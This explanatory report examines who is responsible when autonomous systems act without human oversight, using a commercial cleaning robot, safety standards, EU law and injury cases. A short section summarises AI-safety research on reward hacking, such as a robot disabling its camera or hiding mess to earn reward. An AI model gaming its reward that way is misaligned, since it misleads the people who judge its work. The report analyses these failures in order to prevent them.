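# Autonomous systems with no human in the loop: who is responsible for what they do

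## What "out of the loop" and "responsible" mean

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that makes decisions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Examples include cleaning robots that work out their own route across a station concourse, programs that trade shares, driverless taxis, and software agents that book travel or move files for someone. Engineers built these systems, companies or public bodies chose where to use them and within what limits, and somebody will probably look at the results later. But no person makes the individual decision to turn the robot or sell the shares, so if that action causes an injury or a loss, nobody can be identified as the person who did it.

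Lawyers, engineers and philosophers do not all use "out of the loop" and "responsible" in the same way. "Out of the loop" can mean that nobody was able to intervene, or only that nobody was expected to. "Responsible" can mean that a person caused a harm, owes an explanation of it, deserves blame for it or has to pay for it.

### In, over and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides, acts and takes in the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces talk of a human "in" the loop to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, and in the weapons debate to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning the human mostly supplies feedback or labels that a model learns from. This is a different job, because someone who labels photographs for a training set has no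 say in what the finished system does with a particular photograph.

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020) provides three definitions that make a convenient starting point. Singapore's data protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), published it as voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI at scale.

- Human-in-the-loop: the system recommends and a person decides. Nothing happens without an affirmative act by that person. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition and then makes the final decision.
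- Human-over-the-loop: the system acts while a person supervises, and that person can take over when something unexpected happens or adjust the settings as the system runs. Many writers say "on the loop" for the same thing. The example is satellite navigation, which plans a route that the driver can alter on the way.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the system decides and acts, and nobody oversees the execution of its decisions. PDPC mentions online shops that recommend products automatically, and an airline whose software forecasts demand and disruption and then optimises the flight schedule.

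PDPC's navigation example is harder to classify than it looks. The driver picks one of several routes on the screen, and making that decision sounds like being in the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stalls, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the process continues, but the person could have stopped it or changed the result, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop.

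An older ten-level scale of human and computer decision-making, developed by Sheridan and Verplank, shows how narrow the line can be. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it decides but leaves the human time to veto. If the human does nothing, the computer acts at level six but not at level five. From level seven upwards the human is out of the loop, because nobody approves or vetoes anything. These upper levels differ mainly in whether the computer informs anyone afterwards always, on request, or at its own discretion, which affects how easily people can find out what happened.

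The test applies to individual decisions rather than whole machines. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. In PDPC's terms, the driver is in the loop for the lane change, over the loop for the route, and out of the loop for the braking.

A person can also be in the loop without exercising any oversight, like a clerk who must click "approve" on every case and does so without reading. Baum and Laux think an attentive supervisor over the loop may protect people better. The three arrangements describe only where a person stands in relation to the system, so whether that person used any judgment has to be established separately.

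### When PDPC would leave people out

PDPC proposes choosing among the arrangements with a grid that rates the probability and severity of harm as low or high. Its example is an online shop that wants to automate food recommendations from customers' browsing and purchase histories. The harm would be a recommendation that does not meet the customer's needs. Its probability could be high or low, depending on how good the system is, but its severity is low because the customer still decides whether to buy. PDPC concludes that the shop can leave humans out of the loop, provided it regularly reassesses the risk. PDPC's one-page guide, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, reduces the grid to a single scale, with recommendation engines at the low end, satellite navigation in the middle and medical diagnosis at the high end.

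The shopping example is easy partly because the shopper decides whether to follow the recommendation before any loss occurs, whereas no human decision comes between the machine's action and the harm when a driverless taxi brakes or a trading program sells. The grid also measures harm to the individual or organisation that the decision is about. That description doesn't quite fit a passer-by knocked over by a robot, because the robot's decision was about the floor.

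PDPC accepts that two axes are not enough, so organisations may also weigh the nature of the harm, whether it is reversible, and whether human involvement is feasible. PDPC notes that having a person approve each decision is unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. The ride-hailing company Grab took humans out of the loop because its model makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, too many for people to review, and because a poor allocation does little or no harm to life. Grab still reviews the model continuously.

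In trading and driving, those two reasons conflict. The harm can be severe, which is a reason for more human involvement, but people are too slow to approve each decision. The grid therefore gives little guidance in these cases. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises letting a person take control or, where that is not possible, making sure the system can shut down safely. The framework does not cover legal liability, so its definitions do not determine who pays for harm. In 2026, Singapore added a separate framework for software agents.

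### The stop button

PDPC defines a human-out-of-the-loop system as one that has "full control without the option of human override". Taken literally, this covers very few systems. Most machines that people call out-of-the-loop have a stop button or a software equivalent, and the shop in PDPC's own example could presumably switch off its recommendation engine.

Other definitions are looser. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) restates the three arrangements for criminal lawyers but omits the words about override. When the human is out of the loop, the system makes and executes the decision "within set parameters", without human input or interaction. The example is a cleaning robot that plans its path around no-go zones. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses "human-out-of-the-loop"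 for the highest level of autonomy, at which the application can work more or less without human intervention under normal conditions, which leaves room for intervention under abnormal ones.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) ranks software agents by the role left to the user. At the fifth and highest level, the user is an observer who can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents agents already in use, adopts those levels and records stop and shutdown mechanisms separately. That seems right, because someone may be able to stop a system that nobody is monitoring.

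In this report, human-out-of-the-loop means that the system decides and acts within set parameters, the limits people fix before it runs, with no person approving or supervising the individual decision. Adding a stop button does not change the classification unless someone has the job of watching the machine and pressing the button, because that person is supervising. The classification can be unclear, as with an operator who has many machines on one screen and is over the loop for those that raise an alarm, but perhaps out of it for the rest. The button can still matter to responsibility, since someone who knew a machine was going wrong and left it running has to explain why.

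Baum and Laux draw the boundary elsewhere. They count a person as on the loop if that person sets revisable limits in advance, which they call anticipatory involvement, or checks the logs once a week. Only synchronous involvement, their term for watching live with the power to step in, matches human-over-the-loop in the narrower sense. Their wider usage is reasonable in that setting limits is a real form of control, but it gives attended and unattended machines the same name, and the difference between them matters a good deal for accidents.

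### Five stages at which people act

Dividing a system's working life into stages shows how little of it the phrase "no human in the loop" covers.

1. Design. The manufacturer, meaning whoever designs and supplies the system, chooses the sensors, writes or trains the software, tests it and decides which settings a customer may change. Updates prolong this stage long after the sale.
2. Setting parameters. The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that puts the system to use, fixes its limits on site: area, speed, schedule, price range, permitted drugs or account permissions. Baum and Laux separate this from design by asking whether people can revisit the choice once the system is in service.
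3. Deployment. The deployer decides to put this system to work in this place, among these people.
4. Running. The system takes in information, decides and acts.
5. Review. Somebody examines logs, complaints and accidents, then changes the parameters, asks the manufacturer for a correction, or withdraws the system.

The fourth stage is the only one at which no human acts. People may be nearby, but none of them decides what the machine does. Grab's model makes thousands of allocations without anyone watching, but people at Grab chose which driver preferences it takes into account, decided to leave humans out of the allocation decisions, and still review the results. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of a legal statement on harms involving AI, stressed the third stage when he told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is always "someone who has decided to deploy AI".

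The stages also form a cycle, and the excuses available to a deployer change over time. A hazard that appears in the first week may be a surprise. If it has been in the logs for ten weeks and nobody has changed the settings, the deployer has in effect chosen to accept it.

Several parties now share what used to be one person's decision. The Singapore Academy of Law describes the decision as spread back along a long chain of causes, which makes it harder for lawyers to identify who was to blame. Investigators have to establish which aspect of the system made it act as it did, which party was responsible for that aspect, and whether that party could have foreseen or reduced the harm. The manufacturer, the owner, a component maker and a software developer could each be responsible.

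### Causing, answering, blame and liability

In 2017 a Singapore metro train in automatic driving mode hit a stationary train, injuring 38 people. Investigators found no human error, according to the Singapore Academy of Law. A protective feature on the stationary train had unexpectedly stopped working, and the moving train registered the stationary train as having three cars instead of six. Asking who was responsible for this collision could mean at least four different things.

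One sense of "responsible" concerns cause. The loss of the protective feature helped to cause the collision, and so did the moving train. Something can cause harm without having intentions or a mind, as loose floor tiles do. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of toxic material, killing her colleagues. She caused their deaths, but few people would condemn her for it. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also have deserved blame.

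Answerability is the duty to explain what happened and why. A railway operator owes its passengers an explanation whether or not it did anything wrong. Meeting this duty takes preparation. PDPC recommends that organisations document how and why they trained and selected a model, so that they can explain its decisions later, and that they ask the supplier for help if they bought the system. Keeping logs is not enough, because a person has to read them and give the explanation.

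Blame is moral responsibility for a wrong. In the handbook chapter's terms, a blameworthy person is a rightful candidate for disapproval or punishment, even if neither follows. Blame normally requires control and knowledge. A person has control if they could have made things go differently, and knowledge if they knew or ought to have known what might happen. A driver who runs a red light, for example, cannot plead ignorance of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. A deployer may likewise have a duty to find out what a machine can do to people before releasing it.

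Philosophers disagree about how much control blame requires. Some hold that a person must be able to influence events once they are under way, and others that freely deciding to start them, knowing the risk, is enough. When a human is out of the loop, nobody has the first kind of control over the individual decision, but the deployer usually has the second. The chapter argues that blaming the machine instead makes no sense at present, because nothing people say or do to an artefact in response can affect it.

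Liability is the legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it need not involve blame. A finding of "no human error" on the metro does not by itself settle whether the operator or a supplier owes the injured passengers money. Criminal liability is most closely tied to blame, since most offences require a fault element: intention, knowledge, wilfulness, rashness or negligence. No court can convict an AI system, because it is not a legal person, but a company is a legal person and can face both prosecution and claims for compensation.

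### The main routes to liability

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The standard is objective. Singapore's Penal Code, for instance, defines acting negligently as failing to do what a reasonable person would do, or doing what a reasonable person would not. Negligence normally covers only harm that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. When a machine runs unattended, a claimant has to find carelessness in the design, the settings, the decision to deploy or the failure to review.

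*Products Liability* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) defines product liability in the United States as the civil liability of a manufacturer or seller for injury that its product causes to a buyer or a third party. An earlier edition explains that American claimants generally need to prove only that the defendant sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, not that anyone was careless. But a machine that hurts someone while working as designed may not be defective.

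Strict liability is liability without proof that anyone was careless. American product liability is largely strict. Lawmakers can go further and impose strict liability on an activity, so that whoever carries it out pays for the harm it causes even if nothing was defective.

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but ordinarily not for what they do outside it. If an employee carelessly causes a crash while driving a company car on company business, the employer is liable too. The rule requires an employee who did something wrong. A company that replaces a cleaner with a robot no longer has that employee, and the robot apparently cannot take the cleaner's place under the rule, because it is not a person and cannot be negligent.

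### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when it seems that someone should be to blame for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Andreas Matthias first applied the term to autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow later applied it to weapons.

Not knowing whom to blame is a different problem. Nearly 200 people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted lights that might have warned the captain. The handbook chapter treats the disaster as a case of "many hands", in which several people were to blame and it was hard to work out each person's share.

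The Law Commission (2025), which reviews the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. It describes situations where "no natural or legal person is liable" for the harm an AI system causes (quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*). Such a liability gap can occur without a responsibility gap, and vice versa. A statute could make a company pay for every accident its machines cause even if nobody is to blame for any of them, and a deployer might deserve blame for a harm that no existing law covers.

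## The cleaning robot: how it works and who sets its limits

Commercial cleaning robots sweep, scrub or vacuum the floors of stations, shopping centres, hospitals and airports, often at night when the building is nearly empty. They are simple enough that we can trace what one does over a whole shift, and almost everything they do depends on choices that particular people made beforehand. This makes it easier to see who could have prevented an accident than it is with most autonomous systems.

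IEC 63327 is the international safety standard for these machines. Its draft second edition, which appeared in Europe as CENELEC's *Automatische Bodenbehandlungsmaschinen für den gewerblichen Gebrauch* (2026), defines automatic mode as one in which the machine "accomplishes its assigned mission without direct human intervention". In this mode, no human is in the loop unless someone supervises the run remotely.

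### One night shift

*General technical specification for Commercial cleaning robot* (2021), a consultation draft from Shenzhen's robotics association (SZROBOT), covers most of the functions a robot would need to scrub a station concourse at night.

Before the robot's first shift, an installer takes it round the building while a laser scanner measures the distance to walls and pillars. Software combines these measurements into a floor plan while working out where the robot is on it, a process called simultaneous localisation and mapping. Small errors build up along the way, so the software corrects the plan when the robot returns to a place it has already scanned. In SZROBOT's mapping test, the robot goes round a closed circuit three times, and each time the plan must join up at the starting point without doubled or jagged walls.

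The installer or the deployer then marks no-go zones by drawing virtual walls on the map, perhaps around an escalator or a glass display case. A virtual wall exists only in the software, so it is only as accurate as the robot's estimate of its own position. SZROBOT lets the robot's position vary by up to 100 mm when it returns to the same spot, so a virtual wall 50 mm from the top of a staircase would offer little protection.

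During the shift, the robot keeps comparing its laser readings with the map, and counts the turns of its wheels to track its movement between readings. It drives up and down the open floor in parallel lanes, slightly narrower than its brushes so that each pass overlaps the last. A robot that just meets SZROBOT's minimum figures cleans 500 square metres an hour for two and a half hours, or 1,250 square metres between charges, so a large concourse takes several trips to the charging station. SZROBOT puts the success rate for docking at 95%, so a robot that docks four times a night would fail to dock about once every five nights, and might stay where it stopped for the rest of the shift.

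Before setting off, the robot tests its sensors. If one has failed, it displays the reason and the customer service details. While the robot is moving, laser scanners, ultrasound sensors or cameras detect objects at a distance. If they detect a person or an obstacle a metre or more ahead of the bumper, the robot must slow down and either stop before touching it or go round it at low speed. Pressure anywhere on the bumper also stops the robot. SZROBOT treats the bumper as the main safeguard and the distance sensors as an addition, although the bumper works only after the robot has hit something. At speeds up to 0.3 metres per second, the robot must stop within the depth of the bumper's cushioning, but this requirement does not apply at higher speeds.

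Other sensors point down at the floor. A sudden increase in the distance they measure means a step or a platform edge, and the robot has to stop. The test in CENELEC's draft uses an edge about 11 cm high, which is lower than an ordinary stair. It covers both a robot that starts beside the edge and one that drives towards it.

At 2 a.m., the robot stops for a suitcase left in its lane. If a guard removes it, the robot may carry on by itself after sounding a warning for at least three seconds. To reach an upper floor, it calls the lift, cancels the ride if it cannot get in within 20 seconds, and switches to the other floor's map when it arrives. If a cable wraps round a brush, the robot alerts the user the deployer has assigned to such faults, and waits if that person is asleep. In the morning, a manager can look up how far the robot travelled, how long it worked and how much floor it covered.

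### Who sets what

The table shows a typical division of these choices. The installer, who maps the building and prepares the robot for service, may work for the manufacturer, a dealer or the deployer. Site staff are the cleaners, guards and shop workers who share the building with the robot. Contracts can assign some of the choices differently, for example when a hospital draws its own map.

| Setting or condition | Who sets it | What depends on it |
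|---|---|---|
| Speed in automatic mode | Manufacturer fixes the maximum; deployer chooses a speed within it | Stopping distance; how much floor the robot covers |
| Reaction delay and braking | Manufacturer | Stopping distance |
| Type and range of sensors | Manufacturer; site staff keep them clean | How early the robot registers a person |
| Map | Installer, sometimes through the robot's own exploration | Where the robot can go |
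| No-go zones | Installer or deployer | Distance from stairs, escalators and glass |
| Schedule | Deployer | Who is likely to be in the building |
| Restart after a stop | Manufacturer builds in the rule; deployer decides whether to use remote restarts | Whether anyone looks before the robot moves again |
| Alerts and user permissions | Deployer | Who hears about faults; who can change settings |
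| Access to lifts and doors | Installer, with the lift company's permission | Which floors the robot reaches |
| Software updates | Manufacturer | Potentially all of the above |
| Cables, bags and open doors | Site staff | Whether the building still matches the map |

The working area is not always clearly a human choice. Under CENELEC's draft, an operator or physical barriers can define it, or the machine can define it by exploring the building. Even when the machine defines the area, somebody has accepted its map and put it into service.

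People can also change the limits without visiting the site. SZROBOT requires that users be able to send a networked robot new maps and install or remove software remotely, so a technician in another city could delete a no-go zone between two shifts. SZROBOT also calls for separate user roles and a log of every login and operation. If everyone shares one password, investigators may be unable to tell after an accident whether the dealer or the night manager made the change.

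Site staff usually can't change the robot's settings, but a guard who props open a staircase door may affect the robot more than most of those settings would. It is hard to criticise the guard if the deployer never explained that the robot's map depended on the door being closed.

### One speed setting, two outcomes

If a robot travels at speed v, takes a time t to react and then slows down at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

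d = vt + v²/2a

The robot travels a distance of vt before the brakes act and v²/2a while braking. Doubling its speed doubles vt but quadruples v²/2a.

Suppose the deployer has set the speed to 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace, and the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.0 m/s². It travels 0.20 m before braking and 0.50 m while braking, so it needs 0.70 m to stop. If a child steps out from behind a pillar 0.5 m ahead, only 0.3 m remains when the brakes act. The robot hits the child at √(1.0² − 2 × 1.0 × 0.3), or about 0.63 m/s, 0.57 seconds after the child appeared. Even a remote supervisor watching live video could hardly have intervened in that time.

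At 0.6 m/s, the same robot travels 0.12 m before braking and 0.18 m while braking, so it stops in 0.30 m, with 0.20 m to spare. The sensors and brakes work as designed in both cases, and the only difference is the speed someone chose days earlier. The robot could have stopped in time at any speed up to about 0.82 m/s.

The deployer may have had a good reason to choose 1.0 m/s, since the floor has to be dry before the first passengers arrive and the same route takes two-thirds longer at 0.6 m/s. Whether the choice was careless depends on what the deployer knew, or should have found out, about the pillar and who would be in the station at that hour. A speed that is reasonable in a locked concourse at 2 a.m. may be unreasonable at 7 a.m., so changing the schedule without reconsidering the speed can make the robot dangerous.

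The manufacturer also had options, though faster electronics would have helped less than one might expect. Even with no reaction delay, the robot would need 0.50 m to brake and would only just stop at the child's feet. Braking at about 1.7 m/s² instead of 1.0 would have been enough. But sudden stops can unbalance a machine that carries a tank of water, and SZROBOT lists both emergency stops and the tank's position among the factors designers must consider for stability. A simpler measure would be to tell deployers the stopping distance at each speed, because they cannot work it out from a menu that shows only "normal" and "fast".

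### Accidents with every setting obeyed

The collision with the child came from a poor setting, but accidents can also happen when the settings look sensible and the robot keeps to all of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to describe five ways this could happen. It defines an accident as a case where a designer had one task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who wrote the paper, expected such problems to matter more as systems became more autonomous.

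The robot in the 2016 examples learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to earn a higher score, called a reward. The functions SZROBOT describes mostly consist of following planned routes on a map, so the 2016 examples only partly apply to commercial floor robots.

**Side effects.** A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. It can do so while keeping to the permitted speed, area and schedule. A designer who rewards only one aspect of a room implicitly treats the rest as unimportant. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to think of damaged walls, shorted sockets and everything else in the building.

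Amodei and colleagues considered penalising any change to the room. The simplest version measures the difference d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. A robot with this penalty would also resist changes that people made, for instance by putting back a chair someone had just moved. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

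"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising the robot for having too much potential influence, so that it would not take a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to spill it. One existing measure of influence, called empowerment, counts how much information the robot's choice of actions could convey to its future surroundings. This measure can be badly misleading, because a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit, for the choice to press it or not. A robot penalised for empowerment might even smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

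Preventing side effects is mainly the manufacturer's job, but the deployer knows where the vases are and can set a no-go zone around them. Amodei and colleagues thought a general solution was worth seeking, because knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports some progress through inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated reward as an incomplete description of what the designer wanted. CENELEC's 2026 draft takes a much cruder approach for real machines, defining hazardous contact as contact with a force above 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kg. That limit protects people better than it protects vases, which fall over at far lower forces.

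A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could disable its camera or cover the mess with something opaque, which is known as reward hacking. A commercial robot is unlikely to do this, but the figures people use to judge it can have the same weakness. SZROBOT's productivity test calculates the area cleaned as the length of the robot's path multiplied by its cleaning width, so a robot that repeatedly cleans one strip does as well as one that covers new floor. A cleaning contractor whose pay depends on such figures has a reason to raise the robot's speed or shrink its no-go zones. The manufacturer chooses the measure, but the deployer can check it by sending someone to look at the floor.

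**Limited oversight.** The imaginary robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside mobile phones. Asking people about every object would settle most doubtful cases but take too much of their time, so the robot has to generalise from a few answers. On a night shift there is nobody to ask. SZROBOT requires sweeping robots to pick up scraps of paper and crumpled sheets, and some of these could be receipts or notes that somebody needs. A manufacturer could design the robot to set doubtful items aside, but it would be easier for the deployer to have someone check the bin before emptying it.

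**Unsafe exploration.** A learning robot may benefit from trying different ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The manufacturer can avoid this by finishing the learning in simulation or a test hall and delivering the robot with fixed behaviour. Even then, the robot explores when it maps an unfamiliar building by itself. It may reach a staircase before anyone has drawn a virtual wall there, with only its drop sensors to stop it. An installer who walks beside it on the first tour removes most of this risk.

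Habits that a robot learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. The deployer decides to move it, but only the manufacturer knows the conditions under which it was safe in testing. Robots on sale still have this weakness. ECOVACS, which makes home robots, warns in its help page *Why does the robot sometimes fail to avoid obstacles?* (updated June 2026) that obstacle avoidance may be less effective in strong direct sunlight and near glass or mirrors. Dust on the sensors can have the same effect. CENELEC's draft specifies light levels between 100 and 1,000 lux for its tests, roughly the range from a corridor to a very bright office. A sunlit atrium can be many times brighter, so a deployer can't infer much from a pass in those tests about how the robot will behave there.

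### The work people do around the robot

A robot's settings also depend on someone having prepared the building. The best descriptions of this preparation come from homes. In *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021) studied 24 Danish households with robot vacuum cleaners, mops or lawnmowers. They interviewed participants in 12 households remotely, toured nine homes, and lent a robot for ten days to each of three households that had never owned one.

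The robots did only the vacuuming, mopping or mowing. People cleared the floor beforehand, maintained the machine and freed it when it got stuck. Because nearly every household now cleaned more often, people also did this work more often. Some removed door thresholds, fitted longer legs to a sofa or replaced grass with tiles to suit the robot. One household failed to clear the lawn, and the mower destroyed a towel. Another participant never ran the vacuum cleaner while out of the house, fearing that they had left something on the floor.

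In 17 of the 20 households with more than one person, a single person was in charge of the robot. In two of these, when that person was out, their partner at home would call or text to ask them to start it. Relying on one person could cause difficulties in a workplace, where the only person who understands the robot may be on holiday when it goes wrong.

None of the participants came close to regretting the trade-off, and one enjoyed cleaning the robot more than cleaning the floor. But Schneiders and colleagues recruited partly through Facebook groups for robot owners, and 22 of their 27 participants were men. People who join such groups probably put up with more trouble from a robot than an average cleaning crew would.

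*A Framework on Division of Work Tasks between Humans and Robots* (2020) describes problems people had with robot vacuum cleaners. The University of Oslo study followed 13 people, some of them elderly, who kept the robots for between a week and about a month. The researchers used diaries, photographs, interviews and their own observations. One participant spent about two hours clearing the floor before a run. Some robots started by themselves, one of them during dinner, and others left the area they were supposed to clean or got caught in carpet tassels. An elderly participant had to rescue cables from a robot that was close to pulling down the lamps. Another participant received an alert while on a train, too far away to help.

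Both studies are small, and an airport has fewer carpet tassels than a living room, but robots there probably still depend on someone preparing the floor. A company that buys a robot to reduce cleaning hours may cut the hours in which staff used to pick up cables. If the robot then pulls a lamp onto a passer-by, it may have operated within its settings and the cleaners may have done everything in their job descriptions, but the deployer failed to assign anyone to clear the floor. Remote staff can help when a robot is stuck, as they do for driverless taxis, but they cannot pick up a cable.

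### What the safety standards require

The current edition of IEC 63327, *Automatic floor treatment machines for commercial use* (May 2021), covers battery-powered and other automatic machines that sweep, scrub, polish or shampoo floors indoors. According to BSI, the British standards body, the machines must work without danger to people or surroundings in normal use, "even in the event of carelessness". Voting on the draft second edition closed on 22 May 2026, and CENELEC lists the new edition's publication date as September 2027. The figures that follow come from this draft and could still change.

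In automatic mode, a machine may travel at up to 6 km/h (1.67 m/s) in open space, and at up to 4 km/h (1.11 m/s) when a continuous wall or obstacle is less than half a metre to its side. Its stopping distance in metres must be less than 1.2 times its maximum speed in metres per second. The robot in the example has a maximum speed of 1.0 m/s, which is below both limits. It must therefore stop in less than 1.2 m, and it needs only 0.70 m.

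The robot would still have hit the child. The draft requires the detection system to avoid hazardous contact with obstacles beyond the calculated stopping distance, and the child appeared at 0.5 m. For objects that enter the robot's path within that distance, the draft includes a test in which someone moves an obstacle in front of the machine. The machine must begin a protective stop, but the test does not require it to come to rest before touching the obstacle. Whether the collision would count as hazardous depends on its force, which depends on the robot's weight and how soft its bumper is.

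SZROBOT is stricter on one point, requiring a robot to stop within 0.5 m after someone triggers the emergency stop. The robot in the example would pass at 0.6 m/s, but at 1.0 m/s it would fail unless its emergency brake were stronger than its ordinary one.

The obstacles in CENELEC's tests are cylinders covered in dark cloth that reflects only 5 to 10% of light, which makes them hard for optical sensors to detect. One is 60 cm long and lies on the floor, and the other stands 40 cm high. These are demanding tests of whether a robot can detect an object, but they can't be used to determine what speed is suitable beside a particular pillar. After an accident, a deployer can use the certificate to show that the machine met a general minimum, but still has to explain the speed setting.

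Under the draft, a machine that has stopped for an obstacle may restart automatically, or a remote supervisor may restart it, if the conditions for safe movement are met. After a detected failure in the safety system itself, the wheels must lock until an operator intervenes. Machines are exempt from several obstacle rules if they weigh no more than 20 kg, stand no higher than 50 cm and do not exceed 1.5 km/h.

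ISO 13482 is a broader standard for service robots. Its current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. The final draft of its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers commercial robots and sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people. That draft was in the approval phase in June 2026. IEC 63327 fits a floor scrubber more closely because it deals specifically with this type of machine and takes precedence over general standards on the same subject.

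### The EU Machinery Regulation

Unlike IEC standards, which are recommendations, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding law on the safety of machines sold in the EU. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from the automation company Pilz. Until then, manufacturers can rely on the Machinery Directive of 2006, which assumes that a mobile machine has a driver on board, beside it or at a remote control, and sets no requirements for machines without one. The Regulation excludes most household appliances, so it covers the station's scrubber but generally not a home robot vacuum.

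The Regulation introduces the role of supervisor for autonomous mobile machinery. According to CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers, the machine must send information and alerts to the supervisor, who can stop and restart it. Like a stop button, this puts a human over the loop only while someone is assigned to watch the robot. Even an attentive supervisor would have been too late to prevent the collision with the child, but could have kept the robot from restarting while the child was on the floor.

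The Regulation also helps to separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the deployer's. A company that has a robot made and sells it under its own name counts as the manufacturer. The manufacturer foresaw that someone might choose a lower speed from the menu, but not that they might alter the software to get round the speed limit. Such an alteration may be a "substantial modification" if it adds a hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective devices and changes to the safety controls.

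The rules for AI in machinery are less settled. In 2026 the EU removed machinery, and the AI components that keep it safe, from the directly applicable high-risk rules of its AI Act. The Council gave final approval to the change in June as part of a simplification package (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that although manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

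In one hypothetical case, a forklift truck's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A cleaning robot with a camera could fail in the same way. SZROBOT requires logs of who used the robot and when it was running, but does not list sensor readings among the required records. The deployer might therefore be unable to explain why the robot did not stop, regardless of who has to pay for the injury.

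## When a service robot injures someone: who pays under current law

Someone injured by a service robot usually has to rely on laws that predate the robot. Shops and restaurants have a duty to keep their premises reasonably safe, and manufacturers are liable for defective products. A court in Chaozhou, in southern China, applied the duty to keep premises safe after a robot knocked down a small child. The family won compensation without having to show why the robot failed to stop.

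### The Chaozhou judgment

In March 2024, a food-delivery robot knocked over a child under four who was running in a restaurant, cutting the child's left eyebrow. The restaurant paid some of the medical costs and waived the meal bill, but it could not agree on compensation with the family, who sued in the Xiangqiao District People's Court (*People's Daily* [人民日报], *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*, 2026).

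The family asked for more than 10,000 yuan, about US$1,400. They argued that the restaurant had no safety signs and had done too little to protect its customers. The restaurant asked the court to dismiss the claim. It said its staff had repeatedly reminded the mother to watch her child, and had gone with the family to hospital and paid costs afterwards.

Under China's Civil Code, businesses that run premises open to the public, such as hotels, shopping centres and stations, are liable for harm if they fail in their duty to keep people safe. The court found that the restaurant had not produced enough evidence that it had met this duty, and that the child's guardian had been careless. It therefore ordered the restaurant to bear 50% of the loss.

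The restaurant's main argument, that staff had warned the mother several times, may have counted against it. If they had, they knew that a small child was running near the robot, and they could have stopped the robot until the child sat down. Spoken warnings are also hard to prove. Xie Zefen, the judge in the case, later advised businesses to put up clear warning signs, plan robots' routes sensibly, inspect the machines regularly, train staff and tell customers where the robots run. A restaurant that does these things can show a court photographs, inspection sheets and training records.

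As reported, the outcome did not depend on the robot's sensors or software. A claim that the robot was defective would probably have required an engineer, whose fee could easily have exceeded the sum in dispute. So for minor injuries, a claim against the business where the accident happened may be the only one worth bringing. The judgment does not bind other Chinese courts, and 50% is not a standard share for robot accidents. A restaurant with good records might pay less, and one that ran its robot through a children's play area might pay more.

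### The Stanford Shopping Center incident

In July 2016, a K5 security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The K5, which was about five feet tall and weighed 300 pounds (136 kg), patrolled the centre with cameras and sensors. Its manufacturer, Knightscope, and the boy's mother gave contradictory accounts of the collision.

The mother, Tiffany Teng, said the robot hit her son's head, he fell face down, and the robot kept moving and ran over his right foot. The foot swelled but did not break, as Farber (2016) reports in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*. Knightscope relied on the robot's video and sensor records. According to KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the company said that the child ran towards the robot, which veered away and stopped, and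 that he then looked back at his parents, ran into the machine and fell. Stacy Stephens of Knightscope added that the robot had recorded no motor fault and none of the vibration he would expect if it had run over someone. Teng told the station that this was "totally not true" and that the cameras might not have captured everything.

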